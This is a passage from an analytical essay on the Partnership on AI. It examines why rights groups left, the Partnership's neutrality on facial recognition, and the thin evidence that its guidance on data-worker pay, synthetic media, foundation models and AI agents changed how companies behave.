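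But PAI took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance". The issue was difficult for PAI because Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported campaigns to ban it.

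This roughly fits Ochigame's argument. PAI spoke out against software that its founders did not sell but stayed neutral on software that they did. Another topic fits the same pattern. Lyons said that PAI had done no research on AI's role in concentrating power in large technology companies, although it had begun a project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely.

A more innocent explanation is that nearly all the experts PAI consulted on risk assessment agreed about the tools' faults, while its partners disagreed about banning facial recognition. But they disagreed partly because some of them sold the technology. A body that works by consensus will tend to avoid subjects on which its largest funders have most to lose, even if no company asks it to.

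### Silent departures and critics who stayed

EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have also gone from PAI's lists, but none of them appears to have published a statement about leaving. They may have shared Access Now's reasons, since all three are rights groups and at least two backed bans on facial recognition. However, when EFF left the Global Network Initiative in protest, it sent a formal resignation letter (EFF, 2013). That initiative also brought technology companies and rights groups together, so EFF's silence about PAI could mean that it left for a more mundane reason, such as a shortage of staff time.

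Even the departure dates are uncertain. VentureBeat still counted Amnesty and Human Rights Watch as members in October 2020. If it was right about Amnesty, the group left within four months of Access Now. But Human Rights Watch had been missing from PAI's own list since January, so VentureBeat may have used an old list.

The ACLU, ARTICLE 19, Upturn and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, were still partners in 2025. Critics continued to speak out while they were partners. While PAI was preparing its work on S.B. 10, several partners wrote separately to the Judicial Council. Human Rights Watch submitted its *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules* (2018) on 10 December. Four days later Upturn (2018) filed comments with AI Now and civil rights groups. They argued that the rules needed significant changes "in order to be constitutionally defensible",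 as Upturn's Koepke put it in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*.

PAI then cited the Upturn comments in its own report, along with a statement by 115 organisations that wanted detention decided on evidence heard in court. Between 30 and 40 partners had suggested or written parts of that report. Critics who stayed therefore got their case into a report published by a body that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had founded. By leaving, Access Now got press coverage and a public reply from Lyons, and could put its staff time into campaigns for bans. But it left alone, not in the joint walkout Ochigame had wanted, and PAI did not change its position in response.

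Charities paid no dues, and membership did not bind them to PAI's conclusions, so the main drawback of staying was the one Ochigame had identified, that PAI could use their names. How much this mattered depends on whether officials took a list of partners as a sign of agreement. PAI said in its disclaimers that the list did not imply agreement, but a busy legislator might see the ACLU on it and never read the disclaimer.

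The clearest restrictions on surveillance came through campaigns outside PAI. Etulain and colleagues found that groups funded by the MIT-Harvard programme linked their work to a ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts and to a New York City law on public oversight of police surveillance. Grantees have an incentive to claim such successes. EFF, which was a PAI partner for most of the time the programme ran, worked on the New York law.

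## Whether the Partnership changed what companies and governments do

When Access Now left PAI, it believed that membership had not changed how companies behaved. Testing that claim means distinguishing four steps: PAI publishes guidance, a company or government cites it, a company adopts it by writing it into its own rules, and the company does something it would not otherwise have done. The last is the hardest to show, because it requires knowing what the company did before and afterwards, and what else could explain the difference.

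The table sorts PAI's main guidance by the strongest evidence for each item. Much of that evidence comes from the timeline PAI published in 2026.

| PAI's work | Strongest evidence | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying and treating data workers (2021) | Adopted | DeepMind rewrote its procedures in 2022 |
| Synthetic Media Framework (2023) | Adopted | 16 organisations described how they applied it |
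| ABOUT ML, on documenting AI systems | Cited | US government bodies cited it; PAI ran three pilots |
| Publication norms for researchers (2021) | Cited | Meta cited them in 2022 |
| Deploying foundation models (2023) | Published | PAI names no adopter |
| Reports on AI agents (2025) | Published | PAI names no adopter |

DeepMind is the closest example of a demonstrated change in conduct, because it changed how its researchers plan their work. That change alone does not establish whether the workers were better off.

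### The people who label data

PAI uses the term "data enrichment" for the human work of preparing data for AI systems and checking their output, such as labelling images or correcting transcripts. Companies often buy this work through online platforms that pay by the task. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites estimates that pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk averages about $3 an hour. Around three-quarters of the platform's workers were in the United States, where the federal minimum wage is $7.25.

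PAI held workshops on the subject in 2020 and published a white paper in 2021. It then worked with DeepMind to turn the paper into rules that researchers could follow. Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, PAI's account of the project, lists five:

- Choose a suitable way to pay, and pay every worker more than the local living wage.
- Run a small pilot before the main project.
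- Pick workers who suit the task.
- Give them verified instructions or training materials.
- Set up clear and regular communication with them.

The pilot affects pay as well as quality. Suppose researchers want to pay $12 an hour and offer $1 for a task they expect to take five minutes. If it takes ten, the worker earns $6 an hour. With a pilot, the researchers would discover this before hundreds of people had done the work.

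DeepMind already had an ethics committee for experiments on people, but its rules did not fit paid labelling well. Under the new process, every team that wants to use human data fills in a form, and staff decide whether the people involved are research subjects or data workers. Projects with data workers go to reviewers from five teams, including legal, security and ethics research. A team with a strong reason can get an exception to most of the guidelines, but it must still pay workers a living wage and give them a way to reach the researchers.

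DeepMind also banned mass rejections without a reason. When a client rejects a large batch of tasks, the workers often lose their pay and their ratings fall. DeepMind also agreed to use vendors only where workers are paid in cash, not gift cards.

DeepMind had practical reasons to keep these specific commitments, because it expected clear rules to save researchers' time and produce better data. Those reasons also make it harder to know how much credit PAI deserves, since DeepMind was already looking for guidelines and might have written similar ones without PAI.

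Some platforms disclosed only a worker's country, so DeepMind let researchers use a national average living wage. In a hypothetical country where the living wage is $6 an hour in the capital and averages $4 nationally, a project could comply with the policy and still pay someone in the capital a third less than the local living wage. Platforms also made it difficult to contact workers or rehire them.

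Nobody outside the project checked the results. PAI and DeepMind tried the new documents with two research teams and asked for the researchers' opinions, which were mostly positive. Jindal reports no interviews with workers, concedes that the effect on them was hard to assess so soon, and writes that PAI "is not positioned to audit AI practitioners". DeepMind's own announcement, *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022), claimed that the changes had "enhanced the experience" of workers but gave no figures for pay, rejected tasks or complaints.

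Later reports about Google's suppliers are discouraging, though they do not test DeepMind's policy directly. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva traced 30 suppliers of data work to five large technology companies, 15 of them to Google. Fairwork, a research project that rates such employers, had assessed four of the 30, and none of those four guaranteed a living wage. Google has guidelines on ethical sourcing, but Silva found so little public information that it was nearly impossible to tell whether they work.

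In the United States, The Nation (2025) reported on workers hired by a contractor, GlobalLogic, to rate the output of Google's Gemini models, and Fortune (2025) covered a complaint that workers there had been illegally stopped from discussing their pay. DeepMind wrote its policy for its own research teams before Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI laboratories in 2023, so the policy may never have covered these workers. The reports suggest that one laboratory's policy had not solved the problem for Google as a whole, but they are not evidence that DeepMind broke its rules.

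Pay did rise in one case that Silva describes, but PAI had no visible part in it. American raters who worked on a Google project through the supplier Appen went from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and a union-backed campaign. About a year later, Google announced it was ending Appen's contract.

An example from academic research shows that changes in conduct can be measured. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors, in a checklist, to report the hourly wage of any crowdworkers they used. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 26 of the 48 papers that used crowdworkers that year (54%) disclosed payment, up from 4 of 34 (12%) the year before. The checklist also asked about ethics review, but disclosure of that rose only from 18% to 19%. The samples are small, and disclosing a wage does not mean raising it. But anyone can repeat the count from the published papers, whereas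 only DeepMind can say what its data workers earn. Hawkins had also helped lead DeepMind's side of the PAI project.

### AI-generated media

PAI's Synthetic Media Framework has more adopters. It covers realistic images, video and audio made or substantially altered with AI, and has separate advice for toolmakers, creators and distributors. The advice deals mainly with consent, disclosure and the difference between responsible and harmful uses.

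PAI also expected supporters to report on how they applied the framework. By the end of 2024, 16 organisations had done so, including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

This reporting makes the framework more than a list of signatures, because each organisation has to describe an actual decision, although the accounts are self-reported. The BBC, for example, described swapping interviewees' faces to keep them anonymous. That is a sensible use of the technology, but broadcasters hid people's faces long before AI, and the BBC might have made the same choice without PAI.

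Academics outside PAI have noticed the framework. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) credits PAI with arranging "initial non-binding agreements on generative AI". Ovadya had earlier written a paper on deepfakes with Claire Leibowicz of PAI, so this view is not entirely independent.

PAI also claims a part in the origin of C2PA, a technical standard for attaching signed information to a picture or video so that viewers can find out where it came from and how it was edited. In its timeline, PAI traces the idea to conversations at its 2019 partner meeting. Leibowicz could easily have mentioned PAI but credits Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times with leading the effort in 2020. Both accounts may be right, since Microsoft and the newspaper were partners in 2019. However, Adobe joined PAI only after January 2020, and Twitter is on none of its partner lists. At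 most, PAI seems to have brought some of the right people together before others built the standard.

Leibowicz also wrote the most detailed study of PAI's work on synthetic media. She interviewed 13 people from companies, news organisations and civil society groups that had taken part in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge or the framework, and ten policymakers who had taken part in neither. She works full-time for PAI and led both projects, though she did the research in her own time for an Oxford doctorate, without editorial oversight from PAI. She acknowledges that people who join such projects probably think well of them.

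Given that sample, the criticism deserves more weight than the praise. An industry interviewee who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". Another participant thought PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but independent enough of the company to be useful. Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could prepare for regulation but not replace it.

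The benefits interviewees described were mostly trust and knowledge. People from rival or hostile organisations learned to speak frankly when they met early and often. They also learned what the technology could not do. One media interviewee concluded from the deepfake detection challenge that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", apparently because the makers of fakes can learn to evade them. A civil society interviewee was surprised at how little detection had improved since. Terah Lyons had offered the challenge as evidence of PAI's influence, but part of what it taught participants was that the detectors did not work well enough.

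### Citations and the incident database

In 2022 Meta cited PAI's publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model that it shared with researchers. The norms are advice on how to weigh possible harms before publishing AI research. The citation shows that people at Meta knew about the advice and wanted to be associated with it, but not that the advice changed how they released the model.

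Openness did not last at Meta either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their models and how they build them. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

Governments have cited PAI more often than companies have. The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force, cites ABOUT ML, PAI's project on how developers should document their systems. PAI also says the "National Security Council" cited it in advice to Congress in 2020, probably meaning the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that was advising Congress at the time. In 2024, five US bodies, including the State Department and the standards agency NIST, cited PAI's policy work. Officials evidently found the work useful, but they may have cited it only to support points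 they already meant to make.

The European Union's code of practice could be better evidence, because it helps companies comply with a binding law. PAI contributed to the drafting, as did many others. To show influence, PAI would need to identify a passage it proposed that survived into the final text.

The AI Incident Database, which PAI launched in 2020, offers developers information rather than rules, so it needs a different test. It contains more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, so people clearly contribute to it. The best evidence of its value would be a developer that changed a product because of an earlier failure it found there. PAI calls the database "an essential tool" but gives no such example in its timeline.

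### Foundation models, agents and the Frontier Model Forum

PAI's 2023 guidance on safe deployment covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. A developer selects its model type and release plan and receives a matching set of recommended practices, with more precautions for more capable models.

How a company releases a model matters because it can modify or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues note that somebody had leaked the weights a week later.

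In 2025 the Partnership on AI published three reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or making purchases. One is about detecting failures in real time. This matters because an agent may delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads the record of what it did. The other two are about governance, one of them at the global level.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all partners, so PAI could present this work to most of the leading American developers. But it names none of them as adopters of the 2023 guidance or the agent reports, although it does name adopters of its other work. That is only weak evidence that developers ignored the guidance and reports, since a company can follow advice without saying where it came from. Even if developers' practices closely matched PAI's advice, it would be hard to tell whether PAI had influenced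 them, because leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, separate from PAI, to develop shared safety practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's AI Safety Fund started with more than $10 million, compared with PAI's entire 2023 revenue of $6.5 million. A small industry group is also better suited to discussing sensitive matters, such as how to protect model weights from theft, than a body with over a hundred members.

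The companies built the Forum as a separate venue for joint safety work on frontier models, and rights groups and universities are not members. PAI had little such work to move there, because its original safety programme had mostly concerned narrower uses of AI. No company left PAI to join the Forum, and Anthropic had not been on PAI's lists. PAI still publishes safety guidance, but it is no longer the obvious place for developers to agree on it.

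Neither membership seems to make companies especially open. All five Forum members that Wan and colleagues assessed scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. PAI members' scores varied more. IBM got 95, the index's highest score ever, but Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the highest scores after IBM, do not belong to PAI.

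### The argument about voluntary rules

Critics of self-regulation argue that companies follow voluntary rules while they are easy to follow and drop them when they become a burden. Meanwhile, the companies' promises can make a law seem less urgent. One policymaker told Leibowicz that companies love NIST's voluntary guidelines "because there's no enforcement".

The transparency scores support the first part of this argument. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the questions and gathered the information on six companies themselves, so the two years are not fully comparable. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The claim about delaying laws is harder to test, because nobody can observe the laws that might otherwise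 have passed.

The best defense of voluntary work is that it can start years before legislation and improve the eventual law. PAI began working on synthetic media in 2018, well before most governments took up the subject. Even policymakers who had not taken part in its projects told Leibowicz that well-timed guidance from a mixed group helped them. A law written without that experience might require labels that are easy to remove or that viewers misunderstand.

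Private rules can also affect behaviour directly, as the NeurIPS checklist did. The conference had something researchers wanted, and it asked them a precise question whose answer everyone could see. DeepMind's internal review works similarly, because a team has to go through it before starting a project. PAI has no comparable hold over its partners, so its guidance is most likely to change conduct when a regulator, a large customer or a company's own management makes it a requirement.

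### What PAI plans to measure

In 2026 PAI announced two projects that could improve the evidence. It will invite organisations, starting with its partners, to publish their actions, progress and results on a Global AI Progress Hub. An annual report will then assess whether those actions had real-world results. A working group that includes people from outside PAI will guide the report's methods.

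For data workers, a useful entry would give hourly pay by country, the share of tasks rejected and the number of complaints resolved, before and after a company adopted the guidelines. Figures from companies that had not adopted them would help separate PAI's influence from a general rise in wages. Someone independent would also need to see payment records or talk to the workers.

PAI did not promise any of this in its announcement. If companies can choose what to submit, they will mostly submit successes, and PAI will have to judge its own influence in the annual report using evidence selected partly by the companies that fund it. PAI could reduce this problem by asking every partner the same questions each year and naming those that decline to answer.
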